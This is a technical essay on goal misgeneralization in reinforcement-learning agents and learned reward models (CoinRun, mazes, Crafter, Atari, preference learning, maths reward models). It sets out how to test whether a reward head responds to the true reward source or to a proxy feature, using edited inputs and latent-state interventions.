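In CoinRun, varying the coin's position during training helped both when a few coins were moved far and when many were moved slightly. Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with randomly placed coins in some fraction of the training levels. When only 2% of the levels had such coins, the agents missed far fewer coins in the test, and larger fractions helped more. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be. An agent trained only with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in it. They placed coins at intervals of a tenth of the level's length, so this agent would have seen coins in three positions, with about two-thirds of them slightly displaced from the end.

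Agents in mazes seem to need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Performance on mazes with the cheese placed fully at random improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

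In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much variety in training levels is enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy is optimal for the proxy goal but not for the true goal. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is usually distinguishing. They built three small grid games and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For comparison, they also trained agents with none or all of the levels distinguishing. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

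With ordinary training, the agents in two of the games, a maze with cheese in the corner and a game of keys and chests, pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third game, where the proxy was a dish that the cheese usually lay on, about 1% was enough to stop this. The 2% figure for CoinRun falls between these, so it would be unwise to treat it as a general threshold.

A short argument shows why rare distinguishing levels may not be enough. Scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels. A policy that is ideal for the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and can lose at most 1 on the distinguishing ones. Its average shortfall is therefore at most

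$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 = \alpha$$

Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then it could stop at the proxy policy. The argument shows only that this outcome is possible.

In CoinRun the shortfall is even smaller, because an agent heading for the end of the level hits some displaced coins by accident. Suppose 2% of training levels have displaced coins and the agent gets 59% of them, as the standard agent did in the ACE experiment. Compared with a perfect player, it loses $0.02 \times 0.41 \times 10 \approx 0.08$ reward per episode out of a possible 10. It is rather surprising that such a small penalty changed the policy as much as it did.

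A reward head that responds to the wall would face a different penalty. In a level with a displaced coin, its prediction is off by the full 10 whether the player runs past the coin to the wall or hits the coin by accident. A reward head may therefore need fewer displaced coins than a policy to learn the right feature, but none of these experiments tests this. Before testing a head, it is worth checking whether its training levels contained even a few displaced coins.

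### Searching for the levels that expose a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that search for distinguishing levels automatically. These methods estimate the agent's regret on each level, which is the gap between the best achievable total reward and what the agent got, and train more often on levels where regret is high. An agent that ignores displaced cheese has high regret on exactly the levels where the cheese is displaced, so it trains on those levels more often.

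In the corner maze with a distinguishing share of 1%, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese, while ordinary training failed. ACCEL, one of these methods, also makes small random changes to its stored levels. When given the exact best achievable reward, it worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested. With only an estimate of that reward, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The estimate was the highest reward the agent had ever achieved on a level. An agent rarely achieves a high reward where chests are scarce, so the method underestimated its regret there.

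Testers of reward heads don't need to estimate regret, because they can use the gap between predicted and actual reward, but they could reuse one of the researchers' displays. For each training setup, the researchers made 122 versions of a single maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. They coloured each square according to the reward the agent earned with the cheese there. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels succeeded at more positions. Such a map shows where a response starts to fail, which a comparison of two positions cannot show. For a reward head, each square's colour would show the reward predicted for touching the object there.

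### What the critic valued, and where the policy went

To find out what the CoinRun critic responded to, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view, and averaged the critic's output. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The comparison at the end of the level is the most informative. A level without a coin gives no reward, so a critic that responded to the coin should have output almost zero at the end of one.

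This design varies the coin and the stage of the level independently, so it can separate their effects, but not the effects of features that occur together at the end of a level, such as the wall and the absence of further platforms. It also reports averages, which could hide the coin's effect if the coin raised the value in some images and lowered it in others. Differences within matched pairs would reveal those changes.

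A critic is also harder to interpret than a reward head because its output rises over a level, which an accurate reward head's would not. With the discount of 0.999 used here, a certain reward of 10 that is 200 steps away is worth about 8.2 now, so discounting alone produces only a gentle rise. The rest presumably reflects the risk of dying on the way, so the critic's higher output near the end of the level is partly a sensible response to having survived.

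To get a hint about which part of the scene raised the value, the researchers mapped the gradient of the critic's output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and sometimes enemies and buzzsaws too. The researchers looked only at the size of the effect because its sign was hard to interpret (buzzsaws could appear to raise the value). They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

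They then changed the game so that the player could walk through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the player stood just to the left of the wall. A policy consistent with the critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. If each arrival counts as an independent trial, the true rate of doing so is above about 97%, with 95% confidence.

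This edit separated the wall from the rightward direction, which moving the coin had not done. The policy does not treat the wall as a destination, and the critic's output does not simply rise with distance. Both conclusions remain somewhat uncertain because the area behind the wall looks unlike any training level, and unfamiliarity alone may have affected either output. A policy that outputs "right" for any unfamiliar image would also have passed through 114 times. Putting a wall without a coin in the middle of an otherwise ordinary level would test the critic more cleanly.

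The policy and the critic differed even though they share a convolutional network and the policy learns with the critic's help. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases in the two parts. Their separate training targets probably contribute as well, since going right was nearly always a good action, whether near the wall or far from it. A reward head that shared the same network would therefore not necessarily match either of them.

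### Colour against shape

In these tests, the proxy was a place or a direction. In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the two candidate goals were the color and shape of a single object. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random each time. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. Langosco and colleagues report that it also occasionally got stuck in a corner.

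The objects were placed at random, so the agent's choice reflects the objects and not their location. But the two objects differ in both colour and shape, and the agent can reach only one of them first. A preference for the gem therefore shows that yellow influenced the choice more than the line's shape did in this pair. It does not show whether the shape had any influence, or whether the agent would have gone to the red line if the line had been alone. In the four-cell design, this test puts the two mixed cells into one maze and records which object the agent chooses. A reward head allows a better test, because it gives a separate prediction for touching each object. Neither choice is wrong, because training never settled whether the goal was yellow things or diagonal lines.

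*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Young (2026), shows that testing one pair of objects is far from enough to settle the matter. They used PPO to train agents in mazes where the goal was one of 12 objects, made from three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and another 96 trained on one goal and then a second. The test added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each of the 108 agents played 100 episodes with each pair, or nearly three million episodes in total. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

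Shape tended to influence these agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. The diagonal cross had the most influence and black had the least. Both experiments used convolutional networks trained with PPO in mazes, so the difference may come from the particular colours and shapes. A bright yellow gem and a thin red line could differ in how easy they are to see. Neither result is a general rule that a tester could apply to a new reward head.

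The choices were far from random. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score similar to a chess rating, then used the scores to predict which object would be more popular in pairs they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were correct 89.73% of the time.

Features of the first goal also still attracted agents after the second stage of training, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. The order of the stages seems to account for only a small part of the variation, though, because a model that ignored it predicted the choices almost as well as the main model. Each agent came from a single training run, so the broad patterns are more trustworthy than the results for any one agent.

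If reward heads behave similarly, a head first trained on levels with the coin by the wall might still respond to the wall after later training on displaced coins. This is speculative, but it is a reason to retest a head after further training instead of assuming that the new data have corrected it.

### Proxies that never coincide with reward

The policy can also pursue an object that a reward head could ignore and still predict reward accurately. In the game Keys and Chests, also from Langosco and colleagues, the agent receives reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the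 keys in the inventory display at the top right of the screen.

Collecting a key always gives a reward of 0 on that step. A reward head's training data for this game would include thousands of such steps, so a head that predicted reward for picking up a key would have a high training error. Collecting keys is a useful proxy for the policy and the critic because they are trained on total reward over an episode, whereas the reward head is trained on the reward at each step. An observer who inferred from the agent's behaviour that its reward head responds to keys would very likely be wrong.

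Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in a grid game with apples, monsters and shields. An apple gives a reward of 1, a collision with a monster gives a reward of -1 unless the agent has a shield, and picking up a shield gives no reward. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and they mostly switched to apples once the monsters were gone. Shah and colleagues point out that even the first agent had all the information it needed, because it had never received a reward for picking up a shield.

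### Changing one feature in Crafter

The most detailed edits of this kind tested a critic in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. Each of the 22 achievements gives a reward of 1 the first time the player reaches it in an episode. Gaining health adds 0.1 and losing health subtracts 0.1. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent on a version that describes the scene as a list of symbols instead of pixels. This let them change one item without altering anything else or risking an oddly drawn picture.

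Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond in an episode and made four versions of each, with both the diamond and the pickaxe, only the diamond, only the pickaxe, or neither. They removed a diamond by replacing it with stone. The critic gave the version with both a higher value than each of the other three in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random ranking. In the same test with iron ore and a stone pickaxe, it valued the version with both highest in 87.67% of 6,567 states. Changing a ripe plant, which the player can eat, to an unripe one lowered the value in 99.31% of 1,883 states.

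They take the diamond result as strong evidence that the critic has learned the rule. It is good evidence that both features matter, but a critic could pass the test without learning any connection between them. For example, a critic that adds 0.5 for a diamond and 0.1 for a pickaxe, regardless of whether the other is there, would pass with values of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 for the four states. The averages of the four cells would reveal this, since the interaction would be zero.

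Other results in the paper make such a critic less likely. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of an early and a late moment in the same episode, the late inventory lowered the value of both scenes in 89.06% of 10,000 episodes. They also report that the critic typically gives a scene with stone a lower value when the player holds a wooden pickaxe. If an extra tool usually lowers the value, but an iron pickaxe raises it when a diamond is in reach, the critic probably combines the pickaxe and the diamond.

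The choice of states also makes a positive result more likely. Every test state came from a run in which the agent was about to collect a diamond, so the combination with both features was real and the other three were edits. If unfamiliar combinations generally lowered the critic's output, the real state would get the highest value for that reason alone. Placebo edits, such as exchanging one irrelevant item for another, would show how large this effect is. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the diamond with stone is not neutral either, because the player can mine stone. All the results come from one training run, so another critic might have learned something different.

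They extended the method to three features at once. For water, they varied the player's health, its thirst and whether any water was in view, which gave eight versions of each of 9,473 states. The critic should value visible water most when the player is both thirsty and in poor health, and it did in 82.25% of states. In a similar test with cows as food, the figure was 83.24%. Testing all eight combinations was manageable because each edit only required changing a symbol.

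This agent's behaviour matched its critic better than the CoinRun agent's did, though not perfectly. In 69.0% of episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava, which carries no penalty. In 71.84% of these cases, the critic predicted a negative total reward just beforehand, so by its estimate, ending the episode at zero was better than continuing. These figures come from observing the agent without intervening, so they do not show that a low value caused it to walk into the lava.

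Testing a reward head on the same diamond states would require a different standard of success. On the step where the player first strikes the diamond, the correct prediction is 1 if both the pickaxe and the diamond are present and 0 otherwise. The main effect of each feature is then 0.5, and the interaction is 1. In CoinRun, an interaction of that size would be a sign that the head wrongly needs the wall as well as the coin, but in Crafter the rules of the game require it. A second diamond earns no reward, so the head also has to use some record of what the player has already collected. The inventory is therefore more than a proxy, and a fall in the head's prediction after an inventory swap could be entirely correct.

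## Feeding edited transitions to a learned reward function

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward of a single step, then edited the input and recorded how the prediction changed. None of the experiments on policies and critics measured a prediction of immediate reward. Each network is a standalone model that reads images of the game, rather than a head on a larger agent, so a test of it covers everything from the pixels to the predicted reward. But like a reward head, it learns to predict the reward that the game returned, so it can pick up a proxy feature in the same way.

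### A rule that fits all the training data

Their simplest game, CoinFlipGoal, is an 11 × 11 greyscale grid in which the agent walks to a goal block. At the start of each episode, the game puts the block in the top left or the bottom right at random. The reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers the block, and 0 otherwise. The network learns from an expert policy's play. It receives two images, $s$ from before the step and $s'$ from after it.

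The game's own rule needs both images. It finds the goal blocks in $s$ and checks whether the agent covers one of them in $s'$. Saliency maps suggested that the network made little use of $s$, so Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a different rule: output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in $s'$, and 1 otherwise.

This rule makes no mistakes on the training data. Each level has a single goal block, which stays in view until the agent stands on it. The reward is 0 while the block is visible and 1 when the agent covers it. Nothing else hides the block, so "the agent is on the goal" and "no goal is visible" are true on exactly the same steps.

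To separate the two, the researchers drew transitions by hand. First they removed the goal from the game entirely, and the network output a value close to 1. Then they put goals in both corners and had the agent arrive at one, and the output was close to 0. With ordinary play, these edits fill all four cells of the four-cell design:

| Agent on a goal | Goal visible in $s'$ | Source of the case | True reward | Approximate output |
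|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | ordinary play | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | ordinary play | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | goal removed | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | second goal added | 1 | 0 |

Let $C$ be 1 when the agent is on a goal and $W$ be 1 when no goal is visible. The main effects and the interaction are then

$$E_C = \tfrac12[(1-1)+(0-0)] = 0, \qquad E_W = \tfrac12[(1-0)+(1-0)] = 1, \qquad I = 0$$

The output depends on the proxy feature and not at all on the reward source. The evidence comes from only a few drawings given to one network, but the outputs are about as far from correct as they could be. A placebo, such as a block of another shade that should not change the output, would have strengthened the evidence.

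A third edit, which put many goal blocks on the grid, showed that the guessed rule is incomplete. The network output a large negative number, but the rule can only output 0 or 1. The alternative rule $\hat r = 1 - n$, where $n$ is the number of visible blocks, fits the first two edits but predicts $-1$ for two visible blocks, where the network's output was only slightly below 0. Extra blocks seem to lower the output by an amount that varies. Training never included more than one block, so the data did not determine the size of this effect.

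The proxy feature here arises because the game draws the agent on top of the goal, so a tester who read only the level generator would miss it. Similar proxies are likely wherever the player collects things. If an orb in Chaser disappears when the player takes it, a reward head could respond to the disappearance alone. The tester could check for this by deleting an orb far from the player between two frames.

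### Seaquest and Breakout without the score

Michaud and colleagues also trained networks on two Atari games, Breakout and the submarine game Seaquest. The input was the latest four frames, and the target was 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise. Both games show the score on the screen. Saliency maps were brightest at the ball in Breakout and at the score in Seaquest.

The timing of the display explains the difference. Suppose the player scores at step $t$. In Seaquest, the new score appears in frame $t$, so the last two of the four frames differ in the score area exactly when there is a reward. The network only has to detect that some pixels changed, not recognise a digit. In Breakout, the new score appears one step later. At step $t$ all four frames still show the old score, and when the digits change, the network has to predict the next step's reward. A Breakout network therefore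 has to rely on something else, such as a ball moving towards nearby bricks.

The researchers then removed the score display and ran the trained networks again. The Breakout network still output 0 or 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest network's predictions became much noisier. Breakout serves as a control, though an imperfect one because the two networks learned different games. If removing the display disrupted every network's predictions, Breakout's should have worsened too.

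Removing the score display produces transitions in which the player earns points but no digits change. The opposite edit would change the digits in a frame where the player didn't score. A Seaquest network that responds only to changing digits should predict a reward of 1 after this edit. The size of a network's response would show how much it had learned about the rest of the game.

A DreamerV3-style head could use the change in Seaquest's displayed score to predict reward. A MuZero-style head predicts the reward before the digits change, so it could not use that change. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning on Atari games.

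They also trained policies with PPO for 10 million steps, using either the true reward or the output of the networks trained with the display on. The table gives each policy's true return.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

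Removing the score did not hurt the learned reward more in Seaquest than in Breakout, even though its Seaquest predictions were noisy. In Seaquest, policies trained on the learned reward earned 41% of the return of policies trained on the true reward when the score was shown, and 58% when it was removed. In Breakout, where the predictions had not changed, the share fell from 39% to 35%. Removing the score also lowered the return of policies trained on the true reward, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest, so the edit may have affected policy learning as well. The table gives no spread between runs, so small differences may be noise.

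### Why a changed prediction can leave the best policy unchanged

The gridworld network gives a clearer example. Michaud and colleagues used it to train policies in a new game, TwoGoals, which has a goal block in each corner. The true reward in this game is 1 when the agent reaches a goal and 0 otherwise, but the network output about 0 at a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. The resulting policies still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

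If we write the slightly negative output as $-k$, the learned reward is roughly $k(r-1)$, where $r$ is the true reward. Multiplying by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Subtracting a constant at every step lowers every policy's return by the same amount if episodes have equal lengths. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the subtraction only gives the agent another reason to reach it quickly.

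The learned reward could fail in a different game. Michaud and colleagues imagine one with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent reaches it. With no goal visible, the learned reward would be about 1 at every step, so the policy would learn to go to this object and would earn no true reward.

Scaling and shifting are not the only harmless changes. Let a potential $\Phi$ assign a number to each state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount. Potential shaping changes a reward function $R$ into

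$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) show that this never changes the best policy. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of 0, every policy's total falls by $\Phi(s_0)$, whatever route it takes.

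For example, suppose an agent goes from a start state to the end through either state A or state B, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The potentials are 4 at the start, 0 at A, 10 at B and 0 at the end.

| Step or route | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| start to A | 0 | −4 |
| A to end | 10 | 10 |
| start to B | 2 | 7 |
| B to end | 5 | −5 |
| total through A | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 |
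| total through B | 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 | 7 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 |

Three of the four rewards have changed, one from 5 to −5, and the first step towards B now looks far better than the first step towards A. But the return from the route through A is still exactly 2.5 higher. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without more knowledge of the environment, only shaping and positive scaling are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

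Suppose that $\Phi$ measures how close the player is to the end wall in CoinRun. A tester who moved the wall would correctly find that the shaped reward responds to it, but a policy trained on that reward would still go for the coin. A head trained on the actual reward of each step is unlikely to learn such a pattern on familiar states, because it would raise the training error, but training does not prevent the head's errors on edited states from taking this form. An edit that changes the prediction therefore shows what the head responds to, but showing that the response would mislead a policy takes a further argument or experiment.

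### What the EPIC distance adds

The raw gap between two reward functions is a poor measure of how much they disagree, since large changes can be harmless and small ones can matter. *STARC*, a framework for comparing reward functions, gives the example of $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$, which are almost identical when $\epsilon$ is tiny but rank all policies in opposite orders.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping, positive scaling and constant shifts. The calculation first puts each reward function into a standard form, using random states and actions from a distribution that the tester chooses. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random next state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over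 random states. The standard form is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

If $R$ contains a shaping term, the three averages cancel it exactly. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 when $\rho = 1$, about 0.71 when $\rho = 0$, and 1 when $\rho = -1$.

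Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance bounds regret, the return an agent loses by following the best policy for one reward function when the other is the true one. The bound holds even if the environment's transition rules change. The gridworld edits lacked this kind of link between predictions and policies. The later *STARC* framework also gives a lower bound on worst-case regret.

EPIC needs the true reward function. A tester with a game's source code has it, but Michaud and colleagues point out that it is missing in most cases where people want to learn a reward. The standard form of EPIC also evaluates rewards on randomly paired states, including pairs that could never follow one another, which is a harder requirement to meet. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues show that learned rewards can be unreliable on these impossible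 transitions, which can make the EPIC distance useless. They propose an alternative that stays closer to possible transitions. For a head that reads a recurrent latent state, it is not obvious what input would represent an impossible transition.

The EPIC distance also depends on which transitions the tester samples. If the coin and the wall coincide in every sampled transition, a head that responds to the wall instead of the coin has a distance of 0 from the true reward. The tester therefore still needs edited states, and can't tell from a single distance which feature caused a disagreement.

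### Distractor features in rewards learned from preferences

Some reward functions learn from comparisons instead of reward values. A person, or a program standing in for one, chooses the better of two trajectories (recorded stretches of behaviour), and the network learns to give the preferred one a higher total. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the totals, the usual model of the choice is

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

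Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested rewards learned from preferences on simulated robots. They used each task's known true reward to label the comparisons. The training set had 52,326 pairs from 324 trajectories, which an expert policy produced with varying amounts of random action. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained policies on the learned reward and, as a baseline, on the true reward. Each policy trained for a million steps, and they averaged the results over three runs.

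| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success of policy trained on it | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher total to the poor policy trained on it than to the successful policy. In Reacher, the poor policy received 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The poor policies had therefore learned to score well on the learned reward, and the fault was in the reward.

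Only five of Reacher's 13 input values affect the true reward: three for the gap between fingertip and target, and two for the force at the joints. The other eight, which include the arm's angles and rotation speeds, are distractors. The policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the learned reward rose slightly with speed. When Tien and colleagues removed distractors from the input and retrained, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed.

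To test the original reward function without retraining it, one would raise the rotation speed and hold everything else fixed. The speed would need to go well beyond the range in the training data. With a slope of 0.02, for instance, a speed of 2 adds only 0.04 to the reward, which looks negligible, but a speed of 100 adds 2. The policy reached high speeds because nothing penalised them.

In the feeding task, removing the distractors did not help, because the main error involved a feature that the true reward depends on. Let $x$ be the spoon's position on a line through the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls with the distance $|x|$. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where $-|x| = x$, so a reward that increases with $x$ fits them. At $x = 0.2$, behind the mouth, the true term is −0.2 and the learned one is +0.2.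 The robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Adding or removing the spoon would not expose this error. To test a continuous feature, the tester has to vary it across its range, on both sides of the correct value.

Tien and colleagues also computed EPIC distances between the true reward and the rewards learned by a larger and a smaller network. On the states from reward training, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward (0.210 against 0.233). It was farther away on the states that policies visited when they trained on the learned rewards (0.707 against 0.598), where a distance of 0.707 means practically no correlation with the true reward.

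### The same training method, different results

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks that deliberately include proxies for the true reward. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success. A reward function that responds to still water would reward the agent for standing still anywhere.

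Recordings of failure would help separate the two, but Chen and colleagues limited low-return recordings to 10% of the data, to imitate settings where failure has serious consequences. They compared ordinary preference learning with their own method, IMPEC, which selects the recordings with the highest uncertainty for a person to rank. On the Lava task, where the agent must also cross a row of lava, the average return over five runs was 8.70 for the ordinary method (standard deviation 12.83) and 17.65 for IMPEC (standard deviation 1.97). The ordinary method's returns varied widely because some runs learned a usable reward and others failed.

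In a separate set of 25 runs, 6 failed with the ordinary method and 2 with IMPEC ($p = 0.082$), so the advantage of IMPEC is suggestive at best. Runs of the same method can end differently, so a test result for one trained reward head can't be assumed to hold for another trained from a different random seed. Chen and colleagues counted a run as failed if its final policy had a low return, which can have causes other than the water. Their observations are lists of numbers, so a tester could easily switch the ripples on and off, both at the goal and away from it, and read the learned reward directly.

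### Swapping the final answer in a language model's response

Language models often train against a reward model, which is a language model with a small reward head on top. It reads a question and a response and outputs a single number. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited the responses and measured the change in reward. Their maths reward models learned from pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, so the source of reward is whether the final answer is correct.

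The CausalRM paper tests reward models with two kinds of edit, 100 of each on seven sets of maths problems. One replaces the correct final answer in a response with a wrong one, and the other replaces a wrong answer with the correct one. The rest of the response stays the same. The paper compares a standard reward model, two published alternatives (GoalRM and InfoRM) and its own model, CausalRM, which splits the internal representation into two parts. The reward head reads only one part, and the other is trained to contain no information about preference.

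| Model | Share that fell (correct to wrong) | Share that rose (wrong to correct) | Average change (correct to wrong) | Average change (wrong to correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% | −0.76 | +0.77 |
| GoalRM | 70.1% | 70.9% | −0.62 | +0.63 |
| Standard | 65.0% | 63.7% | −0.48 | +0.51 |
| InfoRM | 29.1% | 27.6% | −0.25 | +0.26 |

With 700 edits in each direction, the standard error of these shares is below 2 points, so sampling error does not explain CausalRM's lead. The standard model did not lower its reward for about a third of the answers that had become wrong. InfoRM's average moved in the right direction although fewer than a third of its rewards did, which suggests that a few large changes dominate the average.

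Testing swaps in both directions rules out the explanation that the model only penalises the mismatch a swap creates between the working and the stated answer. Such a model would lower the reward when a correct answer was made wrong, and would appear to pass. But it would also lower the reward when a wrong answer was made correct, and CausalRM raised it in 86.6% of those cases. A useful placebo would be to rewrite the answer in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

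The swaps measure sensitivity to the reward source, but a model that does well on them could still respond strongly to length or flattery. Testing only for invariance to proxies is also insufficient, because a head that outputs 5 for every input would pass. The four-cell design includes two tests of each kind. For a head that responds only to the coin, the sensitivity differences $y_{11}-y_{01}$ and $y_{10}-y_{00}$ should both be 1, and the invariance differences $y_{11}-y_{10}$ and $y_{01}-y_{00}$ should both be 0. For the gridworld network of Michaud and colleagues, the sensitivity differences are both 0 and the invariance differences are both 1.

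One test of each kind is not enough either. Head B in the earlier invented example would pass if the tester only deleted the coin at the wall and added a wall where there was no coin, but the other two differences would show its fault.

Yang and colleagues tested invariance to length by grouping correct responses by length and comparing the average reward of each group. The group averages had a standard deviation of 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.14 for a version without the split, which works like InfoRM. This test is observational, and longer solutions probably belong to harder problems, so difficulty may confound the comparison. A cleaner test would intervene on length by padding a response without changing its answer.

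The flattery experiment used training dialogues in which the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" had been added to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was added to 30% of both. Training with the added phrase, rather than on clean data, lowered the standard model's accuracy on dialogues like those in training by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. These dialogue models were trained separately from the maths models in the swap test, so the low sensitivity to the phrase and the high sensitivity to the answer were measured in different networks.

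## Editing the latent state that the reward head reads

The edits described so far changed a game, an image or a text, which the whole network then processed. Suppose a tester deletes the coin at the end of a CoinRun level and the head still predicts 10. The prediction evidently does not depend on the coin in that level, but either the encoder left the coin out of the latent state or the head ignored the information about it there. A latent edit changes the latent state directly, bypassing the encoder, so the immediate change in the prediction depends on the head alone.

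The answer determines how to repair the agent. A head that does not use information about the coin in its input could learn to do so from a set of edited levels, with the rest of the network frozen. If that information never reaches the latent state, retraining the head won't help, and the encoder has to change.

### Encoder or head

Write $s$ for the latent state and $g$ for the head, so that the predicted reward is $g(s)$. The tester plays a matched pair, once with the coin and once without, and records the latent state each time. If $\Delta s$ is the difference between the two and is fairly small, the prediction changes by roughly

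$$g(s+\Delta s) - g(s) \approx \nabla g(s)\cdot \Delta s$$

where the gradient $\nabla g(s)$ lists how strongly the prediction reacts to each number in $s$. The product can be near zero because $\Delta s$ is near zero, which puts the fault in the encoder. It can also be near zero because the latent state moves in directions to which the head does not react.

The length of $\Delta s$ alone is a poor guide to whether the latent state records the coin, since a few small changes could hold all the information about it. A more direct check is to freeze the encoder, compute latent states for all four cells of the four-cell design, and train a new head on the true rewards. If the new head predicts 10 for the coin alone and 0 for the wall alone on levels held out from training, the latent state records the coin. This result is evidence only about the encoder, because the original head may use the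 same latent state differently.

### Swapping the whole state

The simplest latent edit uses two inputs, a base and a source. The tester runs the network on both, replaces the base's latent state with the source's, and lets the computation continue. Researchers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the method is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way, as matched pairs do.

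For a DreamerV3 head, a swap at the step of interest reveals nothing new, because the head reads only the latent state and therefore outputs $g(s_{\text{source}})$, the same prediction it gives for the source. The swap is still worth running to check the editing code, as Liu and Chen (2026) did in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They added the full difference between two latent states to one of them. In all 1,536 test cases on newly trained models, the result matched the other state and its predicted future within numerical error.

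Swapping the whole latent state is informative when later inputs still come from the base run. For example, the tester can swap the state several steps before the player touches the coin, then continue with the base run's images and actions. If the later reward prediction follows the source run, the latent state already held the relevant fact at the time of the swap.

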